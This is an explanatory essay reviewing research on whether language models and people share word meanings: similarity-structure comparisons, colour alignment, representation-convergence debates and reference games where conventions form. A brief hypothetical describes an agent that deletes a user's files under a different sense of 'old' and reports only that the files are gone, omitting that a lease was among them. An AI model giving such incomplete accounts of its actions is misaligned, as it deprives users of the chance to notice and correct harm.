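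The models gave little warning of these errors. For 41 per cent of the questions DeepSeek answered wrongly, it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. On common words with new meanings, its stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance. A user therefore cannot rely on getting a clarifying question about what she means by "old". She may not think to explain it either, since people overestimate how many others share their concepts.

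Real contracts were harder than the invented vocabularies. On 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, GPT-5.6-terra made 320 errors without the contracts' definitions. Adding the definitions corrected 163 of these errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, which the model did not have. Some of the counted errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which a model drafted. When two other models checked 20 of the contract answers against the sources, both supported only 13.

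Many systems also give a model only the passages that a search picks out as relevant. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the definition in only 29 to 44 per cent of cases. So the distributor's model could follow every definition it is given and still report a name that the contract does not cover.

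## Comparing the similarity structures of people and models

A user can define a word or two in a prompt but has to leave most words undefined. Researchers can check many words at once by comparing how people and a model relate them to one another. For example, a person might judge that orange is closer to red than to green, and that red and green are the furthest apart of the three. Those judgments form a small similarity structure. If a model's judgments about a hundred colours have the same pattern as people's, the model and people agree on how each colour relates to the others, even though neither has defined any of them.

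### Two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, correlates two tables of distances, one for people and one for a model. Each table lists the distance between every pair of items, and these distances can come from ratings, embeddings or recordings of brain activity.

| Pair | Person's rating of the difference | Distance between the model's embeddings |
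|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 2 | 0.10 |
| orange and green | 3 | 0.35 |
| red and green | 4 | 0.40 |

The columns use different scales, but they put the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible value.

Two similarity structures can correlate fairly highly even when their individual items do not match. Suppose two people rank pairs drawn from ten shades of red and ten of blue by how different they look. They agree that every red-blue pair differs more than any pair of reds or pair of blues, but otherwise rank the pairs at random. Of the 190 pairs, 100 combine a red with a blue, and agreeing on that division alone gives a rank correlation of about 0.75. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, cite a comparison with a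 correlation of 0.95 in which the individual items did not match at all.

### Matching without labels

Representational similarity analysis assumes that the model's "red" corresponds to the person's "red". Unsupervised alignment drops this assumption. An algorithm receives the two tables without the names and matches the items. Researchers use the names only afterwards, to count the correct matches.

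Suppose the person's distances are again 2, 3 and 4, and the model's three colours are labelled A, B and C instead of by name. A and B are 4 apart, A and C are 3 apart, and B and C are 2 apart. There are six ways to match the letters to the person's colours. For each one, the algorithm can compare the model's three distances with the person's and add up the squared differences.

| A | B | C | Sum of squared differences |
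|---|---|---|---|
| green | red | orange | 0 |
| red | green | orange | 2 |
| green | orange | red | 2 |
| red | orange | green | 6 |
| orange | green | red | 6 |
| orange | red | green | 8 |

Only the matching in the top row fits. If all the distances were equal, all six matchings would fit, and we could not use the tables to tell red from green. Larger structures can have the same problem. For example, twelve colours spaced evenly around a circle can be matched to themselves in 24 ways, because turning the circle or flipping it over can leave the distances unchanged. The method therefore needs a structure uneven enough that only one matching fits.

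Kawakita and colleagues used Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which also allows an item to divide its weight among several partners. It looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

GWD = min over Γ of Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in one table, D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight that links item i with item k. A difference between two distances adds to the sum only if i is matched with k and j with l. When three items each carry a third of the weight, the formula gives two ninths of the figures in the table above, because it multiplies two weights of one third and counts each pair twice.

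There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match two sets of 93 colours one-to-one, so no computer can try them all. The software starts from a random assignment and improves it step by step, which can leave it stuck on a poor one. Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times for each comparison and kept the assignment with the lowest sum, without looking at the names.

### Ninety-three colours

The human data came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who rated the differences between 93 colours from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the differences between the same colours, which they received as hex codes rather than words. A hex code specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit, so FF0000 is pure red. Kawakita and colleagues also calculated the distances between colours in two standard coordinate systems: RGB, which uses the screen's three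 lights, and LAB, which is designed to approximate perceived differences.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB coordinates | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB coordinates | 0.60 | 5 |

Guessing would match one colour on average. GPT-4's correlation is only slightly higher than LAB's, but its matching rate is 91 per cent against LAB's 4. GPT-4 cannot simply have calculated distances from the hex codes, or it would have done about as badly as RGB, so it must have learned something about how people judge colours. The prompt did cue it to consider people, since it began by saying that people had described the colours with hex codes.

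A low matching rate is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 matched only 11 colours, but most of its errors put a colour near the right one. The colour-blind group matched the typical group on only 7 colours and GPT-4 on only 1, although its judgments correlated with both at between 0.57 and 0.67. Colour-blind people mostly make themselves understood when they talk about colours with everyone else, even though their colour structure differs, so a failure to match does not show that two parties mean different things by their words. The human tables are also averages over hundreds of people, and an average can match a model better than any one person does.

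### Translating between models, and between brains

If two language models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's embeddings into the other's without examples of the same text embedded by both. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a translator, vec2vec, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained it on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another.

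Vec2vec maps both sets of embeddings into a shared space and out again. It is trained to produce translations that a second network cannot tell apart from the target model's own embeddings, to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other model and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages. Jha and colleagues then translated the embeddings of new passages and looked for the nearest of 8,192 embeddings from the target model. The nearest was the correct one at least 82 per cent of the time for all 20 combinations of models in their main test. Some combinations were easy because the models already used similar coordinates. For the difficult ones, Gromov-Wasserstein matching found almost no correct partners, although it had the advantage of being given candidates that included the correct embeddings.

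The translator, which had been trained on general questions and Wikipedia passages, was much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On hospital records, its accuracy was still 100 per cent between two related models, but it was 60 per cent or less for most combinations and 1 per cent for one. Evidently, two models can arrange topics in broadly the same way even when the translator can't match their representations in a specialised field.

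Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that a translator can make two clouds of points coincide as wholes and still match individual points to the wrong partners. For example, turning a circle of evenly spaced colours by one place leaves the same shape but puts each colour where its neighbour was. In their experiments with networks that break embeddings into separate features, training without pairs failed in this way on real data, but known pairs for as little as 1 per cent of the data were enough to correct it.

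People can serve as a benchmark for these methods. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. For every two people, an algorithm searched for a rotation to map one person's responses onto the other's, using photographs that only one of them had seen. In tests on 515 photographs that all eight had seen, translated responses matched the right photograph 78 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. Rotations fitted on known pairs reached 88 per cent. Human brains thus respond to pictures similarly enough for their responses to be matched without labels, although not perfectly. The scans recorded responses to photographs, not words, so they support only an indirect comparison with language models.

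### Whether all models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks approach a common representation of the world as they become more capable, whether they learn from images or from text. If they are right, a model trained only on text would come to represent the similarities between things much as a model trained on images does.

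Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model finds the ten pictures nearest to a given picture, and a language model finds the ten captions nearest to its caption. The score for that item is

s = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / k

where N₁ and N₂ are the two sets of neighbours and k is 10. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models had higher average scores. The scores themselves were low. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with one pair of models, the average was 0.135, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

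Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures, and the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, two models may agree on the nearest neighbour of a car because there is only one other car. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the models agree about broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to the measure, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. But Koepke and colleagues also found that pairs of models of the same kind continued to agree as the collection grew, which suggests that vision and language models really differ in fine detail.

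Another dispute concerns size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Longer embeddings raise some similarity scores even between unrelated data. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score from any pair of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recorded how high the scores went when nothing corresponded. If τ is the threshold that such scores rarely exceed, the corrected score is

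max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

The correction reduces a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 to 0.125. After it was applied, measures based on all the distances mostly stopped rising with model size, while agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues' revised claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that models converge on which things are close to each other but not on one overall geometry.

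*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that models converge on relations at every scale, but much less on exact distances. The researchers linked the whole collection of items in each model with the shortest possible network and counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, but agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths.

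Shi and colleagues found a weakness in each position. Every such network contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared ones, so the result mostly repeats the test of neighbours. Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a genuine trend when it adjusts for the search over layers. In one family of models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. Whether models converge on an overall geometry is therefore still open.

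The results also depend on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model. With detailed captions, language models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to agree more with the vision model (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation was only 0.26 with short synthetic captions. Even the best combinations of vision and language models shared little more than 30 per cent of their neighbours, while two models of the same kind shared about half.

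Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, offer a reason for this partial agreement. They prove that, under idealised conditions, separately trained systems learn the same structure up to a rotation if their training treats the same situations as belonging together. For example, training can pair two people's descriptions of one scene, which share the scene but not the wording. Next-token prediction instead links the beginning of a document with its continuation, so a language model also learns about style and phrasing. A small text model trained on paired descriptions scored 0.184 on Huh and colleagues' test, compared with 0.154 for a language model more than 600 times its size. However, the proof assumes that each observation determines the whole scene, and captions never contain enough information to do that.

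Models might share a structure without using it. To test this, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked for the direction inside each model that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. They used 1,446 known words to fit a rotation between two models' directions, then applied it to other words. In one test, they took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" from a model trained only on text and added it to a second model's processing of a photograph of a dog. The second model answered that the picture showed an elephant. This shared structure therefore affects what the models do. Unlike vec2vec, the method needs a dictionary to start with.

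### Sensory, abstract and figurative language

People learn much of what they know about flowers by smelling and touching them, so sensory words are a natural place to look for differences between people and models. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 18 scales included how pleasant a word is, how easy it is to imagine, and how strongly people experience what it refers to through each sense or through movements of each part of the body.

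| Median correlation with people | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |

People disagree more on some scales than on others, so Xu and colleagues also compared individuals. GPT-4 agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other on sight, touch, taste, sensations inside the body and hand movements. It did worse on hearing, smell and the other movements.

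GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and it improved most on the scales closely related to vision. For sight, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Xu and colleagues think the images helped, but they had no version of GPT-4 trained without images to compare, and the two models differed in other ways that OpenAI had not disclosed.

Text alone contains a good deal of sensory information. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of Chinese words on 11 scales for the senses and movement. They then used simple regressions to predict the ratings from representations learned from text. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 on average and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. An earlier group of Chinese speakers had rated some of the same words, and their ratings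 correlated with the new ones at 0.623. Although the two figures cover different sets of words, they suggest that the text-based predictions were nearly as close to the new ratings as a second group of people's ratings were. The distances between words were also partly recoverable, with a correlation of 0.54. Because the regressions were fitted to human ratings, these results show that the information is present in the text, but not that a language model would use it unprompted.

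In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for 293 abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and verbal association. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. For each category, the researchers also correlated how often a model used it for each word with how often people did. The best model's correlation with people averaged 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did not reliably match people better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

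The human figure is a very high standard because it compares the averages of two groups. A single person's associations would match a group's average less well, as would a single model's. The people in this experiment responded to German words and the models to English translations, although a second experiment with different words gave a similar result. Neither the averaging nor the difference in language explains why the models mentioned feelings so rarely.

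The same researchers found a much smaller gap when they asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales for qualities such as colour and emotion. The best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. Models apparently encode a word's connection with emotion, but their output doesn't reflect this unless they are prompted for it. Asking a model to rate words therefore gives a more human picture of its associations than reading its prose does.

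A figurative phrase can mean something different from what its words mean. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences, including "I'm feeling under the weather" and "This food is gas", which is slang for very good food. The ratings covered 40 questions about each sentence, such as whether it was sarcastic. The researchers treated each sentence's 40 ratings as its position and calculated the distances between sentences.

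GPT-4's average ratings for each type of sentence correlated with people's, mostly at 0.60 to 0.90. With the first of two prompt versions, its distances between sentences correlated with people's at about 0.50 to 0.85, most strongly for conventional and emotional sentences. A small Llama model's correlation on sarcastic sentences was 0.007. Three Gemma models of different sizes had largely similar patterns.

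Bollepally and colleagues interpret the lower correlations for distances than for averages as a sign that similar answers can come from different underlying representations. But they calculated both measures from the same ratings and did not examine any model's internal activity. Each average covers 20 sentences, which cancels out much of the noise, while each distance depends on only two, so some of the drop would occur even if the models understood every sentence as people do. The comparison between two groups of people should show how much, but the paper gives its correlations as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. If the lower range is correct, GPT-4 is close to the human level on its best categories.

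### Blind people and the words for colour and light

People born blind learn colour words mainly from what others say, as a model trained on text does. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born blind understood and responded to the concept of colour much as sighted people did. Psychologists have also directly compared the similarity structures of blind and sighted people, first for colours and later for verbs.

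Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, reanalysed 24 blind and 20 sighted people's ratings of how similar verbs were in meaning. For verbs of light, such as "glow" and "twinkle", a separate sighted group's ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of the sighted participants and at 0.93 with those of the blind participants. The blind participants judged these verbs as sighted people do, even though they had never seen anything twinkle. An earlier study had predicted the same judgments well from a simple language model, which suggests that both groups learned these similarities largely from language.

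Bao and Hasson looked for differences behind these similar ratings. They took word embeddings of 300 numbers each and searched for the subset that best predicted each group's judgments. The two groups' subsets were nearly the same for verbs of light but differed for verbs of motion, which blind people seemed to connect more with social and mental life. This result is less secure than the ratings because each category had only about 105 pairs of verbs, and many different subsets of the 300 numbers could have fitted them.

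A blind person can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that orange lies between red and yellow, yet be unable to pick out the red tomatoes on a stall. Few people would conclude that she means something else by "red". If she doesn't, then a text-only model's inability to see doesn't by itself show that the model means something else by it. The comparison has limits, since she has other senses, a body and intentions, and can ask a friend to choose the tomatoes.

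### What a match leaves open

GPT-4's 85 matches are good evidence that it and people give the same colour labels the same places in the similarity structure. If GPT-4's labels had been scrambled, so that it treated the code for red as people treat blue, the code for blue as they treat yellow, and so on, the algorithm would still have matched the colours by their positions, but the labels of the matched colours would have disagreed.

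A match between the two tables is not evidence of what the labels refer to. As with Felix, Rex and the mat, one can permute what all the words refer to without changing a number in either table, so Quine's inscrutability of reference remains even when the match is perfect. Something outside the tables has to connect the labels with colours. For hex codes, it is an engineering standard under which a screen that receives FF0000 emits red light. For a blind person's "red", it may be the community she learned the word from.

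Someone who identifies meaning with conceptual role can accept all this and still count the match as evidence of shared meaning, but the match covers only part of that role. A table of distances between colours doesn't include the fact that red lights stop traffic or that red ink on a bank statement indicates a negative balance.

Distances also don't determine where a word stops applying. If the user had also judged her files by age, she and the agent could have produced identical tables of the distances between files. She might still have called a file old after five years and the agent after one. The agent would then have deleted a three-year-old file that she wanted to keep.

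## Whether people and models reach common terms in conversation

A short conversation could have saved the three-year-old file. If the user had asked the agent what it planned to delete, she would have discovered that it called files old after one year, and they could have agreed on five. People often start a conversation with different words for a thing, or different ideas of what a word covers, and still end up understanding each other. A model whose words don't match a user's at first might therefore learn to match them, and researchers can test whether it does.

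### Common ground and the reference game

Common ground is what two partners in a conversation take to be understood between them. It includes what they expect anyone to know, such as the usual meaning of "lease", and what they have established together, such as which lease they are discussing. They add to it by offering descriptions and accepting, questioning or changing them. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that people put only as much effort into this as their purpose requires. Air traffic controllers need perfect accuracy, whereas people chatting in a checkout queue need only be polite.

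Psychologists study this process with the repeated reference game. One partner, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out from a set. The figures are often tangrams, which are silhouettes made of simple geometric shapes and have no usual names. The same figures come up several times, so researchers can follow how the descriptions change. The two partners respond to the same object and to each other, as in Davidson's triangulation.

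Human pairs usually become more accurate while using fewer words. In an example from *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this kind of agreement on a name a conceptual pact. It is temporary and specific to the two partners, so another pair may settle on a different name for the same figure. One pair in Zeng and colleagues' study referred to an object as "the one we worked hard on last time", which would be useless to anyone else.

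Some people keep changing how they describe an object instead of settling on a term. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) had 200 people describe everyday objects repeatedly, and excluded 35.5 per cent of them from the human benchmark for this reason. Some of those excluded apparently thought the rules required them to vary their wording. The human results therefore describe people who do form conventions.

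Early results for models were poor. *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of people raised their accuracy from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds of a tangram game. Pairs of five leading models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, did not form comparable conventions.

### GPT-5 with a person and with a copy of itself

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of pair: two people, a person and GPT-5, and two copies of GPT-5. Each pair played 50 turns with the same 10 tangrams, each appearing once in each of five blocks. The partners swapped the roles of director and matcher after every turn. After each choice, both learned which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had picked. The researchers did not tell the human players whether their partner was a person. They recruited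 168 students and kept the data from 109.

| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy by the end | Words per description at the start | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the mixed pairs communicated to some extent. But their final accuracy was well below the initial accuracy of human pairs.

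To measure whether partners settled on common terms, Jones and colleagues compared each description of a figure with the pair's previous description of it:

overlap = number of words in both descriptions / number of different words in either

For example, "leaping dancer" followed by "dancer" has an overlap of 1/2. Overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs, but reached only 0.30 in mixed pairs. GPT-5 pairs had the highest overlap throughout, about twice that of human pairs by the last block.

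The two copies of GPT-5 communicated almost perfectly without shortening their descriptions. In human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions of the figures were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5 per cent in pairs of GPT-5. GPT-5's other descriptions were mostly of shapes and angles, sometimes with an analogy mixed in.

Memory may explain much of GPT-5's accuracy with its copy. A model can reread its whole context, so a matcher that receives nearly the same 56 words again can look up which figure they described last time. Few people could remember ten descriptions of that length, but a name like "the ice skater" is much easier to recall. The copies improved by using the results of earlier turns. They began at 56 per cent accuracy, so they did not simply understand each other's descriptions from the start.

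When paired with GPT-5, people often proposed a short name that it then failed to adopt. They also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in how much it reused descriptions that had worked and those that had failed. In every other combination of partners, the one describing the figures reused more of a description if it had worked the last time.

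A second experiment tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. Jones and colleagues told it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 mixed pairs using this prompt with 39 using the original one and 32 human pairs. With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs were no longer than in human pairs, and just over half of the descriptions were now analogies. Accuracy improved a little but remained far below that of human pairs, and the overlap also stayed lower.

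The prompt made GPT-5 seem more human, though evidently it could still be hard to understand. With the original instructions, 12 per cent of its partners thought they were playing with a person. With the new ones, 59 per cent did, which was no different from guessing.

Two copies of GPT-5 given the humanlike prompt combined short messages with high accuracy. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners must interpret the figures similarly before they can build on each other's descriptions. For example, two people may both interpret a figure as a dancer when GPT-5 interprets it differently. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not separately measure how each partner interpreted the figures. Researchers could test this by asking people and the model to name every figure before the game, then checking whether pairs fail most often on the figures they named differently.

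OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5, so GPT-5's accuracy with people does not reliably predict theirs. The comparison between model-model and human-model pairs is more useful because it shows that success between two copies of a model does not always carry over to a person.

### Why two studies disagreed

Zeng and colleagues found that pairs of models got worse at a picture-matching task with practice. They used photographs of baskets, which are hard to name and harder than tangrams to compare to people or animals. One model, the director, described 12 baskets in order, and the other, the matcher, arranged a set of pictures to match. The two could exchange as many messages as they liked, kept the same roles throughout, and repeated the task over four rounds. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off to keep replies quick.

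Accuracy rose from 80 per cent to over 90 among the 32 human pairs and fell from 92 per cent to 77 among the 18 GPT-5.2 pairs. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and dropped by about 15 points a round. When the person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and did not improve.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, or added new details to a description that had already worked. As a matcher, it often repeated the director's entire description, where a person would have typed "got it". Some human matchers asked for clarification at first and then gave up.

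In June 2026, members of both research groups investigated the disagreement in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 basket games, each between copies of GPT-5.2 or copies of GPT-5.5. In half of the games, the director's prompt called for concise but informative descriptions. In the other half, it required descriptions of one or two words in later rounds.

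With the milder prompt, pairs of GPT-5.2 used about 1,250 words a round and pairs of GPT-5.5 about 710. The forceful prompt cut these totals by 63 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 76 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's descriptions of all 12 baskets shrank from about 59 words in the first round to 33 in the last, or fewer than three words per basket, with an accuracy of 97.5 per cent. The names for the baskets included "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye".

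Zeng and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies disagreed because of their prompts. This explains the difference in length well but the difference in accuracy less convincingly, because Jones and colleagues' model pairs reached 99 per cent accuracy without being told to be brief, and accuracy in the June games was high with both prompts.

A difference in memory may explain more. In the January study, GPT-5.2 kept the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, so it could read that a phrase had worked but could not see which basket the phrase referred to. Jones and colleagues kept the earlier pictures in the model's context, and so did the June study, which also marked the right and wrong choices. The June study included no games without the earlier pictures, so its results don't show how much keeping them mattered.

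Reasoning may have mattered too. In a few trial games in the January study, pairs of GPT-5.2 models with reasoning switched on scored between 83 and 100 per cent in every round, with no steady decline. This is weak evidence, because there were at most two games at each setting and a single basket was worth 8 percentage points.

Pairs of different models had more trouble. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 began at 25 or 33 per cent, depending on which was the director. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro began at 92 or 83 per cent but finished at 50 either way. These results, again from only one or two games each, are consistent with the idea that two copies of a model have an advantage because they interpret the pictures in similar ways.

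The studies also raise the question of how much shortening matters, since a long description can also identify the right basket. People save effort by writing less, but a model has no such incentive unless its training or prompt supplies one. Zeng and colleagues reply that between people, a short, reused name is also evidence that both partners now rely on the same way of seeing the object. A model told to shorten its descriptions may produce similar names without checking that its partner shares that view. In some of the less accurate games, the director kept using names such as "dark round basket" that did not distinguish the basket from others.

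### Shared words without a shared history

Two partners may use the same words because they agreed on them, or because they would have chosen those words anyway. Wang and colleagues compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 playing a tangram game with recordings of 42 human pairs playing a similar one. To tell the two explanations apart, they made artificial pairs by combining a round from one pair with a round from another, choosing rounds in which the speakers described the same figure at a similar stage of the game. The speakers in an artificial pair had both described the figure before, but never to each other.

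If two people agree to call a figure "the batman", someone from another pair will probably call it something else, so the shared name should disappear in an artificial pair made up of speakers from different pairs. Among people, about one in five turns in real pairs contained terms that the partners shared, and such terms were rare in artificial pairs. With GPT-5, about 98 per cent of turns contained shared terms in both kinds of pair, so the copies used much the same words whether or not they had talked to each other.

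However, the measure was unlikely to detect a pact between models. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens and people's about 7, and two 59-token descriptions of the same figure will almost inevitably overlap. The models also had fewer opportunities to form pacts. The director was not allowed to reveal the two-letter label on each figure, and the game ended if the director did so. As a result, models described each figure 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

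It is clearer that GPT-5 did not become more efficient. By late in the game, people used about 30 per cent as many content words as at the start, while GPT-5 still used about 90 per cent. Its copies nevertheless succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds, because they had learned the same vocabulary in training and could understand each other from the start. A person talking to the model may need its terms explained.

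### Training a model to form conventions

Developers can reward a model for being both understood and brief. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, in simulated games with four pictures. At each turn, the model produced four descriptions of the target, and another model guessed which picture each one meant. Suppose all the pictures show dogs and the target is a brown dog catching a frisbee. The results might look like this:

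| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| brown dog jumping for a frisbee on the grass | 9 | right |
| brown dog with a frisbee | 5 | right |
| the animal in the middle of the lawn | 8 | wrong |
| dog outside | 2 | wrong |

The training method finds the shortest description that worked, which here has five words. It then pairs this description with every other one that was longer or led to a wrong guess. If u* is the shortest successful description, the pairs are

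(u*, u), for every u that is longer than u* or fails

and training makes u* more probable relative to u. "Dog outside" loses despite being shorter, because the listener guessed wrong.

None of these comparisons involves an earlier round, so nothing directly rewards the model for shortening a description over time. Descriptions get shorter because the listener can see the previous turns. Once it has learned which picture is "brown dog with a frisbee", the word "frisbee" may be enough to identify it, and that word then becomes the shortest successful description.

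Vaduguru and colleagues tested the trained models with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, the messages became 41 per cent shorter and success increased by 16 per cent; with tangrams, the figures were 29 and 27 per cent. The listeners also responded faster to these models than to models trained without the combined reward.

Rewarding both success and brevity was necessary. A model rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7 per cent longer over the game. When a model was rewarded only for brevity, its messages became so cryptic that another model, acting as the listener, did little better than chance.

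These results are more encouraging than those for GPT-5 and its human partners, but the task was easier. There were four pictures instead of ten, and the model was always the speaker. The human listeners could only click on a picture, so they learned the model's names for the pictures but could not propose their own. For the tangram games, the researchers had also trained the model's visual system on people's descriptions of tangrams. That may have given it a more human way of seeing the figures, which Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 lacked.

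Models can learn something similar from examples of human conversation. Hua and colleagues used 2,000 television scripts, in which characters often mention a thing in full and later refer to it more briefly, to train two small models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the same pattern. The models then played a game that involved describing a word, such as "dustpan", without using it. Over six rounds, Gemma's descriptions shrank by 26 per cent and Llama's by 14 per cent, though neither had trained on the game. Gemma's ended at 31 characters on average, compared with 17 for people who formed conventions.

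Brevity has risks outside a game. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model could keep a product recommendation short by leaving out something the buyer needs to know. An agent with the same incentive might report only that the old files are gone, even though a list of their names would have let the user notice that the lease was among them.

### What partners leave unsaid

Conversation also depends on what partners share before either of them speaks. Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, measured this with the Tacit Understanding Index, which they based on the party game Wavelength. A player might see a scale from "calm" to "crowded" and have to decide where "beach" belongs on it. If h is the person's position on a scale from 0 to 1 and a is the model's, their score is

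TUX = average over items of (1 − |h − a|)

A person who puts "beach" at 0.3 and a model that puts it at 0.5 score 0.8 on that item.

The study included 241 people and 200 fictional characters, played mainly by Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Both groups also answered questionnaires about personality and ways of thinking. When Li and colleagues matched each person with the most similar character, the average score was 0.667, compared with 0.651 over all characters. The difference is statistically reliable but very small, so the profiles captured only a little of what makes people's judgments differ.

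The scores are not impressive, because two players who choose positions uniformly at random will be a third of the scale apart on average and so will also score 0.667. The main analysis has no comparison with pairs of people, which would help to interpret the index. The instructions also differed, since people were asked to guess where a like-minded person would put each item, while the characters were asked to answer from their own point of view.

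People also say things indirectly. If someone answers an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do", they are probably declining it. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an implicature. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to chatbots and sorted them by whether the sender wanted information, guidance or a response to a feeling. For instance, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is a request for guidance phrased as a statement.

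When 51 people sorted the messages, pairs of them agreed 61 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4o gave the most common human answer for 26 of the 30 messages, or 87 per cent. GPT-4 did so for 22 and GPT-3.5 for 10, no better than guessing. On a typical message, only about 72 per cent of people chose the most common answer. GPT-4o's score is therefore high by human standards, though partly because it gives typical answers. These models are now several generations old.

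Hota and Jokinen then told GPT-4o and four weaker models which kind of response each message called for. People rated the resulting replies as more relevant and better overall. Knowing what a user implies evidently helps, but the researchers supplied that knowledge. In a real conversation, the model would have to work it out or ask.

### Finding and repairing a difference

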